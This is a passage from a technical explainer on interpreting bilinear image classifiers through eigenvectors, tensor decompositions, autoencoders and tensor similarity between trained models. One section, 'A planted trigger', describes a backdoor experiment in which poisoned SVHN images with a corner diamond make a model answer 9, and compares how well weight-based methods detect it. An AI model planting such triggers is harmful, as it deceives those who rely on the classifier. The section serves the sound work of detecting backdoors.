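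Sharkey warned in 2023 that the choice of directions for describing a bilinear layer would always be "somewhat arbitrary". Using pixel coordinates at least makes that choice visible to everyone. To check whether strokes depend on the embedding's scaling, one can decompose both Q and the merged matrix EᵀQE and compare the strongest pictures. Strokes that appear in both lists don't depend on it.

### Strong weights with little effect

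Mean activations, the data-based alternative to eigenvalues, have a short formula. Let S be the second-moment matrix of the data, the average of xxᵀ over the images. Eigenvector i then contributes

λᵢ vᵢᵀSvᵢ

to the logit on average. S takes one pass through the dataset to compute and works for every class.

Neighbouring pixels show how the order can change. They usually have similar brightness, so suppose that

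S = [[0.5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5]] and Q = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]].

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | vᵀSv | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1)/√2, the difference | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1)/√2, the sum | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The difference has three times the weight of the sum but a third of its average contribution, because neighbouring pixels rarely differ much.

Sharkey similarly argued that the data should influence the choice of directions, because the largest directions in a bilinear layer's outputs depend on the inputs as well as the weights. One way to do this for a class matrix Q is to decompose S^½QS^½ instead of Q. Each eigenvalue then equals its direction's average contribution, and the product of the image's overlaps with any two directions averages zero. In the example, this gives the same two directions in the opposite order, but in general the directions change too.

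The corresponding formula for telling digit A from digit B is λᵢ vᵢᵀ(S_A − S_B)vᵢ, where S_A and S_B are averages over the images of each digit.

Weighting by data also hides weaknesses that don't show up on ordinary digits, such as the bright border values in models trained without noise. An audit of a classifier should therefore examine both the eigenvalues and the average contributions.

### Letting several classes fix the directions

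Canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition removes the requirement of right angles. It builds all the class matrices from one shared list of images a₁, a₂ and so on:

Q_c = C(c,1) a₁a₁ᵀ + C(c,2) a₂a₂ᵀ + …

C(c,r) is the weight of image r in class c, and it can be positive or negative. The logit is still a weighted sum of squared overlaps, but the images can overlap with each other.

This would be useless for a single class, because one matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues (2016) explain in *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that, above rank one, a matrix never has unique factors without extra constraints, whereas a three-way array usually does. Each additional class must use the same images with different weights, which rules out most of the alternatives.

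Take the templates a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6) and two classes that use them differently:

Q₁ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ = [[1.64, 0.48], [0.48, 0.36]],

Q₂ = aaᵀ − bbᵀ = [[0.36, −0.48], [−0.48, −0.36]].

Both templates raise the first class's score. For the second class, a raises the score and b lowers it. The eigenvectors of Q₂ are about (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), with eigenvalues 0.6 and −0.6. Those of Q₁ are the blend and the difference, so the two matrices give four pictures, none of which is a or b.

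Now multiply Q₁ by the inverse of Q₂:

Q₁Q₂⁻¹ = [[1, −8/3], [0, −1]].

This matrix isn't symmetric, so its eigenvectors don't have to be at right angles. They are the two templates, a and b, because multiplying the matrix by a gives a and multiplying it by b gives −b.

The method works because both classes share the matrix A, whose columns are a and b. With the class weights in diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂,

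Q₁Q₂⁻¹ = (AD₁Aᵀ)(AD₂Aᵀ)⁻¹ = A(D₁D₂⁻¹)A⁻¹.

The columns of A are therefore eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the ratio of a template's weights in the two classes, here 1 and −1. If the ratios were equal, the product would be a multiple of the identity matrix and every direction would be an eigenvector, so the templates would be impossible to recover. This method is called Jennrich's algorithm.

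### When the answer is unique

Kruskal's criterion gives a more general guarantee. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018) state the criterion in *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable*. A sum of r terms is unique if

r ≤ ½(k_A + k_B + k_C − 2)

and all three Kruskal ranks exceed 1. "Unique" ignores the order of the terms and the scaling of vectors within a term. The criterion also guarantees that no shorter sum exists, as *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025) notes.

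For class matrices, A and B both contain the images, and C contains the class weights. If the r images are linearly independent, k_A = k_B = r and the criterion only requires k_C to be at least 2, which means that no two images can have proportional class weights. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) identifies this as the case in which Jennrich's algorithm works. The two-template example just meets the criterion because all three Kruskal ranks are 2.

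A classifier with two classes can't benefit, because its decisions depend on a single difference matrix. The guarantee also covers only slightly more images than the internal space has dimensions. With ten classes and 512 dimensions, it covers at most 516 images.

A bilinear layer already looks like a CP decomposition, since its raw tensor is a sum of one term per hidden unit. With 512 units and weights in general position, that decomposition even satisfies Kruskal's criterion, because 512 + 512 + 10 is more than 2 × 512 + 2. But this doesn't make the hidden units the classifier's true components. The raw tensor includes the antisymmetric part, which never affects a logit, and symmetrising the tensor removes the guarantee. A unit's product can be written as

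(w·x)(v·x) = ¼(t w·x + v·x/t)² − ¼(t w·x − v·x/t)²

for any nonzero t, so even a single unit has endless pairs of squares.

### Fitting trained weights

Trained class matrices are never an exact sum of a few shared terms, because training leaves small random-looking values everywhere, so the analyst has to choose a number of terms R and accept some error. Sidiropoulos and colleagues point out that finding the exact rank of a tensor is NP-hard and that choosing a useful number of terms usually involves trial and error.

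This code applies Jennrich's algorithm to ten class matrices after reducing them to their R strongest shared image directions:

```
K = eigh(sum(q @ q for q in Q))[1][:, -R:]
core = stack([K.T @ q @ K for q in Q])        # ten R x R matrices
M1 = tensordot(randn(10), core, 1)            # two random mixtures of classes
M2 = tensordot(randn(10), core, 1)
vals, F = eig(M1 @ inv(M2))
images = (K @ F).T                            # one shared image per row
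D = inv(F) @ core @ inv(F).T                  # should be nearly diagonal
```

The diagonals of D are the class weights. Large values off the diagonal mean that the classes don't share R images.

Complex eigenvalues are another warning. Two classes with logits x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂ give

Q₁Q₂⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]],

which has the eigenvalues i and −i. No pair of real images can produce both logits. Three can, for example x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, because 2x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂².

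The algorithm is also sensitive to noise because it reduces ten matrices to two. Beltrán and colleagues proved that every algorithm of this type is numerically unstable on an open set of tensors, so the failures are not isolated. The components of the two-matrix problem can be far more sensitive to errors than those of the full tensor. By their analysis, for a large number r of random components, the two-matrix problem has at least about a 5% chance of having a condition number above 4r². For r = 50, this threshold is 10,000, so in the worst case an error of 0.0001 in the weights could change the components by about 1.

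The usual alternative is to fit all ten matrices at once by minimising the squared error, with Jennrich's result as a starting point. But the best fit may not exist. Suppose the two logits are 2x₁x₂ and x₁², and the analyst asks for two images. The images (1, δ) and (1, 0), with weights 1/δ and −1/δ in the first class and 1 and 0 in the second, give

2x₁x₂ + δx₂² and (x₁ + δx₂)².

The error approaches zero as δ does, but never reaches it. At δ = 0.01 the fit consists of two almost identical pictures with weights of 100 and −100. De Silva and Lim show in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that tensors without a best two-term approximation fill a region of positive volume. Measuring the error differently doesn't help. Near-duplicate images with huge opposite weights are therefore a sign of a failed fit rather than two opposing features.

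A penalty on the size of the factors prevents the weights from growing without limit, but Sidiropoulos and colleagues caution that using one without a good justification can create "artificial results and a false sense of security". Requiring the images to be orthogonal also works, but it brings back the original problem. Sidiropoulos and colleagues also mention forbidding negative values in all the factors, but this suits only tensors without negative entries, and class matrices usually have some. Forbidding negative pixels in the images while allowing negative class weights would give every picture a single colour, but it would not prevent a failed fit. For example, the images (1, δ) and (1, 0) have no negative pixels, but their opposite weights still grow without limit as δ shrinks.

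The papers by Pearce and colleagues do not report a CP decomposition of a digit classifier, so it is unknown how many shared images a trained model needs or whether they look like strokes. A careful test would involve fitting the decomposition from many random starting points and keeping only the images that recur.

### Dictionaries and curved sets of features

Another way to allow overlap is dictionary learning, which describes each input with a few entries from a long list. The list can have more entries than the input has dimensions. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying it to the bilinear tensor itself. The closest published work applies it to a network's activations instead, using bilinear autoencoders.

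An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input x and reconstructs it. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, reconstruct the table of all pairwise products, xxᵀ. Each dictionary entry, or latent, computes

zᵢ = (lᵢ·x)(rᵢ·x),

and the reconstruction is the sum of zᵢlᵢrᵢᵀ over the latents. For an input with 1,024 values, the table has about a million entries. Training never has to build it, because the inner product of two latents' matrices is (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ).

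A penalty makes each latent respond strongly to a few inputs and weakly to the rest. It uses the ratio L₁/L₂ of the latent's responses across a batch of n inputs, rescaled to

(L₁/L₂ − 1)/(√n − 1).

This density is 0 if the latent responds to only one input and 1 if it responds equally to all of them. For 25 equal responses among 100 inputs, it is 4/9. Shrinking all the responses by the same factor doesn't lower the penalty, so the penalty doesn't push latents towards switching off. Dooms and Gauderis reduced the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without making the reconstruction worse.

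They also add an optional bottleneck that groups latents which vary together. Each group is a quadratic form with its own eigenvectors, and it can describe a curved set of inputs. For example, the inputs for which (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² = 1 form a circle in the plane of v₁ and v₂, and changing the plus sign to a minus gives a hyperbola. A dictionary of single directions would need several entries to cover the circle and would not show that they are related. A group also describes near-tied eigenvectors more naturally than two separate pictures do.

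Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years in activations from the language model Qwen3-0.6B. They inspected about 50 groups, and roughly half had visible structure beyond straight directions. They chose the most interesting examples to publish.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compares three kinds of latent in a newer Qwen model. "Atomic" latents are single squares, "composite" latents are sparse combinations of squares from a shared list, and "quadratic" latents have no such restriction. Quadratic latents reconstructed the activations best and atomic ones worst. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, but most quadratic latents used nearly all the available dimensions. The simple shapes therefore depend partly on the sparsity the designers imposed.

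Individual latents also vary between training settings. When only the sparsity penalty differed, they agreed by 15–50%, while the overall subspace agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity. As with tied eigenvectors, the subspace is more reliable than the individual directions used to describe it.

These autoencoders describe the inputs and contain no information about what a classifier does with them. There is a simple way to connect the two, because a logit is a linear function of the pairwise products. Replacing xxᵀ with its reconstruction gives

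xᵀQx ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (lᵢᵀQrᵢ),

so lᵢᵀQrᵢ is the weight that a class gives to latent i. An autoencoder trained on digits could in this way express all ten class matrices in terms of one dictionary of strokes. Neither paper tries this, since both study language models, and both leave tests of whether the latents affect a model's behaviour to future work.

The disadvantage of a learned dictionary is that the explanation depends on data again. A trained latent's shape can be computed from its weights, but the training data determines which latents exist. A dictionary learned from ordinary digits would be unlikely to include patterns on the border, so it could miss the overfitting visible in the eigenvectors of the classifier's own weights.

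## Comparing two trained models through their weights

A class matrix describes one trained classifier exactly. But training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so a second run with the same settings produces a different classifier. If the two classifiers have much the same eigenvectors, those eigenvectors probably reflect the digits and the training settings. If they don't, an eigenvector that looks like the top stroke of a 5 is partly a result of chance, even if it accurately describes the classifier it came from.

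### Do the same eigenvectors come back?

In the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues compared MNIST models of the same size from five training runs. They paired the models' eigenvectors by rank and averaged the cosine similarity of each pair over the digits. For the top eigenvectors, the similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9 depending on model size, and it was generally higher for wider models.

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues instead took each positive eigenvector of a 300-dimensional model and searched another model for the eigenvector with the highest cosine similarity. They compared eigenvectors in pixel space because the two models' internal coordinates are unrelated. When the other model was also 300-dimensional, the best matches had a similarity of about 0.9 for the top five or so eigenvectors per digit, which are roughly the ones the classifier needs to stay within 1% of its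 full accuracy. When the other model had only 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.5 to 0.6.

A cosine of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32°, and means that 72% (0.85²) of one picture's squared length lies along the other. For a cosine of 0.55, this share is only 30%. Pearce and colleagues point out that pictures with such moderate similarities can still look alike, and give matching eigenvectors for the digit 3 as an example. This is plausible, because moving a thin stroke by a pixel or two reduces the overlap a lot without changing what a viewer sees.

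The narrow model's width also limits how well it can match the wide model, whatever it learned. All its pictures, for all ten digits, are combinations of the 30 rows of its embedding, so none of its eigenvectors can fully match a picture from the wide model that lies partly outside that 30-dimensional space.

### How the matching affects the result

Pairing eigenvectors by rank can make two models look less similar than they are. If both models have the same two strokes for a digit but in opposite order, the method compares each stroke with the wrong one and may find a similarity near zero. The high similarity of the top eigenvectors is therefore fairly strong evidence that the models are similar.

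Searching for the best match has the opposite problem, because the best of many candidates scores well even if the two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes this problem in comparisons of whole networks, where researchers often compute the similarity of every pair of layers and report the highest. Deeper networks have more pairs, so they score higher by chance.

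Chance is unlikely to explain a similarity of 0.9 on MNIST. A 300-dimensional model has perhaps 150 positive eigenvectors per digit. If these were random directions among 784 pixels, the best match to a given picture would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1. But most of the pictures are smooth and have their ink in the middle, so they vary in fewer than 784 independent ways. If they effectively varied in 30 dimensions, the best of 150 would typically reach 0.5. The best of 15, about as many as a 30-dimensional model has, would reach about 0.36. Some of the gap between the wide and narrow models may therefore arise because the wide models have more eigenvectors to match, and a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 is not overwhelming evidence of shared features.

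Gröger and colleagues recommend breaking the correspondence between the two networks and then repeating the procedure, including the search for the maximum. For digit eigenvectors, one could compare each of one model's eigenvectors for the digit 3 with the other model's eigenvectors for the other nine digits and keep the best match. If those matches also reached 0.8, the high scores would show only that both models contain pen strokes. The workshop paper does not report such a baseline.

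Neither method handles nearly equal eigenvalues well. If a second model has the same two strong eigenvectors, but rotated by 40° within their plane, each eigenvector has a cosine of only 0.77 with its partner, even though both pairs span the same plane. One can compare the subspaces directly by computing the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂, where the columns of U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases for the spans of the two sets of eigenvectors. These singular values are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces, and in this example both are 1.

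Work on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that apply dictionary learning to a model's activations, suggests that this comparison is worth making. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that the features learned from different random seeds overlapped less as the dictionary grew and more with further training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a direction as recurring in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine with it was at least 0.7. On average, a direction recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but many recurred in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

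The unstable directions still spanned much the same subspace in each run, but removing them damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also checked whether letting several directions share one match had inflated their results. Strict one-to-one matching gave almost the same matched set.

Eigendecomposition adds no randomness of its own, so any difference between two models' eigenvectors comes from the models. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained too, so it can give different directions for the same model from one training run to the next.

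### Why raw weights cannot be compared

Matching covers only a few directions from each model. Many different sets of weights give the same classifier, so we can't use the simpler method of writing all of each model's weights as one long list and computing the cosine between the two lists. Reordering the hidden units changes nothing as long as their output weights move with them, and 256 units have more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible orders. Swapping a unit's templates w and v, or doubling one and halving the other, also leaves every logit unchanged. So does multiplying the embedding by any invertible matrix and undoing this in W and V. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes similar symmetries in other kinds of network, including sign flips and the rescaling of adjacent layers.

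The raw cosine can overstate or understate how similar two models are. For example, a classifier with one hidden unit, w = (10, 0) and v = (0, 0.1), and an output weight of 1 has the logit x₁x₂. The table compares it with two other classifiers that have the same output weight.

| Other classifier | Its logit | Cosine of raw weights | Cosine of symmetric matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = (0, 0.1), v = (10, 0) | x₁x₂ | 0.01 | 1 |
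| w = (10, 0), v = (0, −0.1) | −x₁x₂ | 0.9998 | −1 |

The first has the same function and almost unrelated weights. The second has almost identical weights and gives the opposite answer on every image.

Symmetric interaction matrices in pixel space avoid these problems because the logits determine every entry. Two models have the same matrices exactly when they give the same logits on all inputs. If only the predictions matter, it helps to subtract the average class matrix from each model first, as with the shared directions.

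### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the symmetric matrices to define tensor similarity, a cosine between two whole models f and g:

similarity = ⟨f, g⟩ / √(⟨f, f⟩ ⟨g, g⟩).

In the version derived here, ⟨f, g⟩ is the average inner product of the two models' logits when each pixel is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The similarity is 1 only if one model's logits are a positive multiple of the other's on every input. Doubling all of a model's logits doesn't change the similarity, although it makes the softmax probabilities more extreme.

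For bilinear models, the average can be computed from the weights without drawing any inputs. Take a single layer without biases and a single class, with the symmetric matrices A in one model and B in the other. The product of the two logits is

(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx) = Σ AᵢⱼBₖₗ xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ,

summed over all four indices. By Isserlis' theorem, the average of xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ is the number of ways to split the four factors into two pairs with equal indices. There are three possible pairings:

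- i = j and k = l, which contributes Σ AᵢᵢBₖₖ = tr(A) tr(B);
- i = k and j = l, which contributes Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ = tr(AB);
- i = l and j = k, which contributes Σ AᵢⱼBⱼᵢ = tr(AB).

The total is

2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B).

With one pixel and A = B = 1, this gives 3, which is the average of x⁴ for a standard Gaussian variable x. For a whole classifier, one adds up the results for the ten classes.

Here are three comparisons with the logit 2x₁² + x₂², whose matrix is A = diag(2, 1). The logit's inner product with itself is 2 · 5 + 3 · 3 = 19.

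| Other logit | 2 tr(AB) | tr(A) tr(B) | ⟨f, g⟩ | ⟨g, g⟩ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² | 8 | 9 | 17 | 19 | 0.89 |
| 2x₁² − x₂² | 6 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 0.62 |
| 2x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The first pair scores 0.89 even though each logit depends more on a different pixel, because both logits rise with the total brightness. The plain inner product of the symmetric weights, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also consider, omits the traces and gives 0.8.

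Tensor similarity needs no matching. If A has eigenvalues λᵢ with eigenvectors vᵢ, and B has eigenvalues μⱼ with eigenvectors uⱼ, then

tr(AB) = Σ λᵢμⱼ(vᵢ·uⱼ)²,

summed over all pairs. Every eigenvector of one model is compared with every eigenvector of the other, and the strong ones count for more. Changing their order has no effect, and neither does rotating two eigenvectors that have equal eigenvalues. Computing this for the MNIST models from different runs would be a useful addition to the matching results of Pearce and colleagues.

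The code below takes each model as its two lists of templates in pixel space (W @ E and V @ E) and its output weights:

```
def inner(m, n):                         # one number per class
    (A, B, P), (C, D, R) = m, n
    H = ((A @ C.T) * (B @ D.T) + (A @ D.T) * (B @ C.T)) / 2
    traces = (P @ (A * B).sum(1)) * (R @ (C * D).sum(1))
    return 2 * ((P @ H) * R).sum(1) + traces

fg, ff, gg = inner(m, n), inner(m, m), inner(n, n)
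whole  = fg.sum() / sqrt(ff.sum() * gg.sum())
slices = fg / sqrt(ff * gg)              # similarity of each class
```

The last line computes the similarity for each class separately. These values, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call slice similarities, show which outputs have changed.

### Adding and removing a digit

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on SVHN, using about 73,000 greyscale training images and a single bilinear layer with 256 hidden units. They first trained the model on the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit at a time up to 9. After a control stage with no change in the data, they removed the 9s from the training set and then put them back. When a class is removed from the training data, a network usually loses the ability to recognise it as training continues, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

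Every saved version of the model, or checkpoint, was compared with every other. Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with 9s from those without. The pattern was much weaker for the cosine of the raw weights and for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between networks' activations, applied here to the logits.

Comparing the models slice by slice showed where the weights had changed. The slice for the digit 9 in the model trained without 9s resembled the same slice in versions from before 9s entered the training set, and had almost no similarity to that slice in versions trained with 9s. This makes sense, because training without 9s only pushes the logit for 9 down. The other slices also changed when their own digits entered the training set.

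Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether separate runs learn the same thing. They trained a second model from a different random seed and on a different subset of SVHN, first without 9s and then with them. They subtracted the earlier tensor from the later one, which left only the change from learning the new digit, and compared this difference with every checkpoint of the first model. The similarity fell when 9s were removed from the first model's training data and recovered when they were put back. Learning to recognise a 9 had therefore changed the weights of both models in a similar way. The subtraction would make no sense with raw weights from different runs, because the hidden units of the two models don't correspond to each other.

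### A planted trigger

The second SVHN experiment used a backdoor, a hidden rule that someone plants by tampering with the training data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues continued training a model on data that included images with a black diamond in the top right corner, all labelled 9. The diamond then made the model answer 9 in 96% of cases. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 85% on the training set and 81% on the test set, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

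To measure how well each method separates the checkpoints before the attack from those after it, they used the score

Δ = average similarity within the two groups − average similarity between them.

For example, suppose two checkpoints from before the attack have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and two from after it have a similarity of 0.93. If every checkpoint from before has a similarity of 0.70 to every checkpoint from after, then Δ = 0.94 − 0.70 = 0.24. A score near zero means that the method barely detects the attack.

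| What is compared | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, slice for 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The outputs on triggered images separate the models most clearly, but only someone who already knows the trigger can make that comparison. Tensor similarity needs no images. An auditor would not know that the attack targets the 9 either, but calculating all ten slices takes little compute, and the slice with the largest change would be a good place to start.

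The raw cosine works better here than one might expect from the two-pixel examples, because all the checkpoints come from one continuous training run and the hidden units keep their order and most of their scale. It would lose this advantage if the models were trained separately.

This is still some way from a practical backdoor detector. The comparison requires a checkpoint from before the attack, and any further training changes the weights somewhat, so an auditor would also have to know how large a change is normal. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at tracing them to particular components. Eigendecomposition might help with the tracing. Subtracting the class matrix for 9 before the attack from the one after it gives another symmetric matrix, and an eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue and a diamond in the top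 right corner would reveal the trigger.

### Differences that no image would reveal

An image made of independent Gaussian pixels looks like static, so tensor similarity is affected by differences between models that would not show up on any photograph or handwritten digit.

Suppose the second of two pixels is black in every real image. The logits x₁² and x₁² + 3x₂² are then equal on every real image, so testing on real images cannot distinguish the two models. Their matrices are diag(1, 0) and diag(1, 3), which gives an inner product of 2 + 4 = 6 and self-products of 3 and 36. The similarity is therefore 6/√108, or about 0.58.

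Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues regard this as a strength. A model can reorganise its computation while its predictions on the test set stay the same, and they argue that an explanation of a mechanism should hold beyond the training distribution. The backdoor supports their argument, since clean images do not contain its trigger. The argument is weaker when the aim is to find out whether two runs learned to classify digits in the same way. In MNIST models trained without noise, large weights on border pixels could lower the similarity even if both models used the same strokes. Training with Gaussian noise should reduce this problem.

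How much the choice of inputs matters depends on the data. In a small test, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained bilinear models to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine distributions. They then measured how closely the tensor similarity between two models correlated with the similarity of their outputs on the kind of numbers they were trained on. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions, including strongly non-Gaussian ones, but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. That number is almost never the second-largest, so a substantial part of the weights had no bearing on the answer. MNIST's border pixels are a similar case.

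The formula can also take the data into account. If S is the average of xxᵀ over real images, the inner product for Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance S is

2 tr(ASBS) + tr(AS) tr(BS).

In the example with the black pixel, S is zero everywhere except in the entry for the first pixel, and the similarity rises from 0.58 to 1. Using S involves the same trade-off as ranking eigenvectors by their average contribution instead of their eigenvalue. Computing both versions of the similarity is more informative than choosing one, because two models that are similar under S but not under independent Gaussian pixels differ mainly in patterns that real images rarely contain. An auditor looking for a trigger would want to examine those patterns.

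## Classifiers with several bilinear layers

With one bilinear layer, each class has a single symmetric matrix whose eigenvectors account for the whole score. A second bilinear layer multiplies the outputs of the first, which are already sums of products of pixel pairs, so the scores depend on products of four pixels. The weights still determine every score exactly, but the single-layer procedure no longer works for the whole network because a matrix of pixel pairs can't represent these products.

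Researchers have tried two methods for classifiers with several bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues apply eigendecomposition repeatedly, from the class scores back to the pixels. Dooms and colleagues rank the internal dimensions of every layer by their effect on the final scores and discard those with little effect.

### Each layer doubles the degree

A network with L bilinear layers computes polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ, which is 4 for two layers and 8 for three. An SVHN image has 1,024 pixels, so a full table of coefficients for one class would have about a million entries with one layer, 10¹² with two and 10²⁴ with three. Many entries repeat the same product of pixel values in a different order, but with three layers there are still about 3 × 10¹⁹ different products.

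The network never stores this table. Its number of weights grows only in proportion to its number of layers, because each layer's weights are reused many times. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the full tensor as a tree, with the last layer at the root, two copies of the layer below it, four copies of the next, and so on. Mathematicians use similar trees to compress large tensors. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the core of a Tucker model, the form behind the higher-order SVD, grows exponentially with the number of axes, whereas the pieces of a tree usually need at most three axes each.

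High degree also makes training less stable. Without constant inputs, doubling the brightness of an image multiplies the logits by 4 in a one-layer model and by 256 in a three-layer one. Dooms and colleagues therefore divide the activations by their average length during training. Afterwards they fold this average into the neighbouring weights, so the finished network is still a polynomial. Dividing each image's activations by their own length would make the network non-polynomial.

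### Splitting the network from the top down

Pearce and colleagues begin with the last layer. For a chosen digit, its interaction matrix gives eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, as in a single-layer model, but these are now directions in the output h of the layer below. The quantity vᵢ·h is a weighting of that layer's outputs, so it has an interaction matrix of its own, which can be decomposed in turn. For two layers, the result is

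logit = Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼ·x)²)²,

where μᵢⱼ and wᵢⱼ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the first layer for direction vᵢ. The formula is exact, and the embedding turns each wᵢⱼ into a picture as before.

Each eigenvector splits into as many new eigenvectors as the layer has dimensions. For a width of 300, the number of pictures grows as follows.

| Bilinear layers | Pictures per digit | Pictures for ten digits |
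|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 900,000 |
| 3 | 27,000,000 | 270,000,000 |

Most of the 27 million numbers in the 90,000 eigenvectors for one digit are redundant, since the two-layer network has fewer than 800,000 weights. Every first-layer matrix in the tree is a weighted sum of the same 300 matrices, one for each output of the layer. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) describe the general trade-off in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Splitting a component into simpler ones makes each easier to describe but adds connections between them, and readers can't use an exponentially large diagram even if every box in it is simple.

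Following only the ten strongest eigenvectors at each split would leave 100 pictures per digit for two layers and 1,000 for three. Pearce and colleagues suggest using the eigenvalues in this way to find the important parts of the tree, but they expect the method to be useful mainly for small models.

The pictures are also harder to interpret than in a single-layer model. Squaring the inner sum produces cross terms, so the logit is no longer a sum of one term per picture, and pictures under the same vᵢ affect each other's contributions. The sign of a first-layer eigenvalue μ doesn't show whether its picture counts for or against the digit, because replacing vᵢ with −vᵢ flips the sign of every μ under it and leaves the logit unchanged.

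### Telling a 6 from a near-6

Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer MNIST model of width 300. For each digit, the last layer typically had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one, whose directions they call P and N. For the digit 6, the first-layer pictures for P and N fall into four groups.

| Direction in the last layer | First-layer eigenvalue | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
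| P, which raises the score | Positive | Sharp lines found in a 6 |
| P, which raises the score | Negative | Vague shapes unlike a 6 |
| N, which lowers the score | Positive | Sharp lines not found in a 6 |
| N, which lowers the score | Negative | Vague shapes like a 6 |

They saw a similar pattern for the other digits. They hypothesize that it helps the model distinguish true 6s from images that only resemble them. Such a lookalike matches the vague 6 under N, which lowers the score, but lacks the exact lines that P responds to. A true 6 also matches the vague shape, but P's strong response to its sharp lines outweighs the drop in score.

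The outer squares complicate this account. Let A and B be an image's responses to the sharp and vague 6 shapes, and C and D its responses to the sharp and vague shapes of other digits. All four are sums of squares and so cannot be negative. If P and N have eigenvalues of 1 and −1, the score is

(A − D)² − (C − B)² = [(A + C) − (B + D)] × [(A + B) − (C + D)].

The first factor measures whether the image matches the sharp pictures better than the vague ones. The second measures whether it looks more like a 6 than like other digits. Here are some invented responses.

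| Image | A | B | C | D | From P | From N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | −4 | 5 |
| Near-6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Clear 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −9 | −5 |
| Blurred 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The first three rows fit the hypothesis. In the last row both factors are negative, so a blurred 3 counts as evidence for a 6. This may do little harm on MNIST, which has few blurred digits. A simple test of the hypothesis is to blur a 3, which should raise its score for 6 if P and N work as described. Pearce and colleagues did not report testing the hypothesis.

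The factorisation may also explain why one eigenvalue of each sign stands out. A product of two different quantities, such as x₁x₂ in the two-pixel example, always has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. P and N may therefore together represent a single product rather than separate evidence for and against the digit.

### One function, two trees

In a single-layer model, the logits determine every entry of the symmetric matrices. With two layers, networks with different matrices can produce the same logits. For example, one network can compute x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ first and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂² on every image.

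Their trees are different. The first network has two eigenvalues in its last layer, because

x₁²x₂² = ¼(x₁² + x₂²)² − ¼(x₁² − x₂²)²,

while the second has only one, which is positive. The number of strong directions in the last layer can therefore depend on how training happened to arrange the computation, even when the function is the same.

Symmetrising fully over all four pixel positions would make the two tensors identical. But Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that this requires building the enormous table and destroys its tree structure, so they symmetrise each layer separately. That removes the redundancy within layers but not the redundancy in this example, where the plain inner product of the two networks is zero after each layer is symmetrised.

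Gauderis and colleagues argue that the natural units of a neural network's computation need not match its layers. Designers choose where one layer ends and the next begins, and the same computation can often be spread over more layers or done in fewer.

### Ranking the dimensions between layers

Dooms and colleagues call their deep bilinear classifiers χ-nets ("Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable" networks). Their algorithm, ODT (Orthogonalisation, Diagonalisation and Truncation), adapts the hierarchical SVD, an established method for tensors with a tree structure. ODT treats all copies of a layer together, so it doesn't have to process an exponential number of branches separately.

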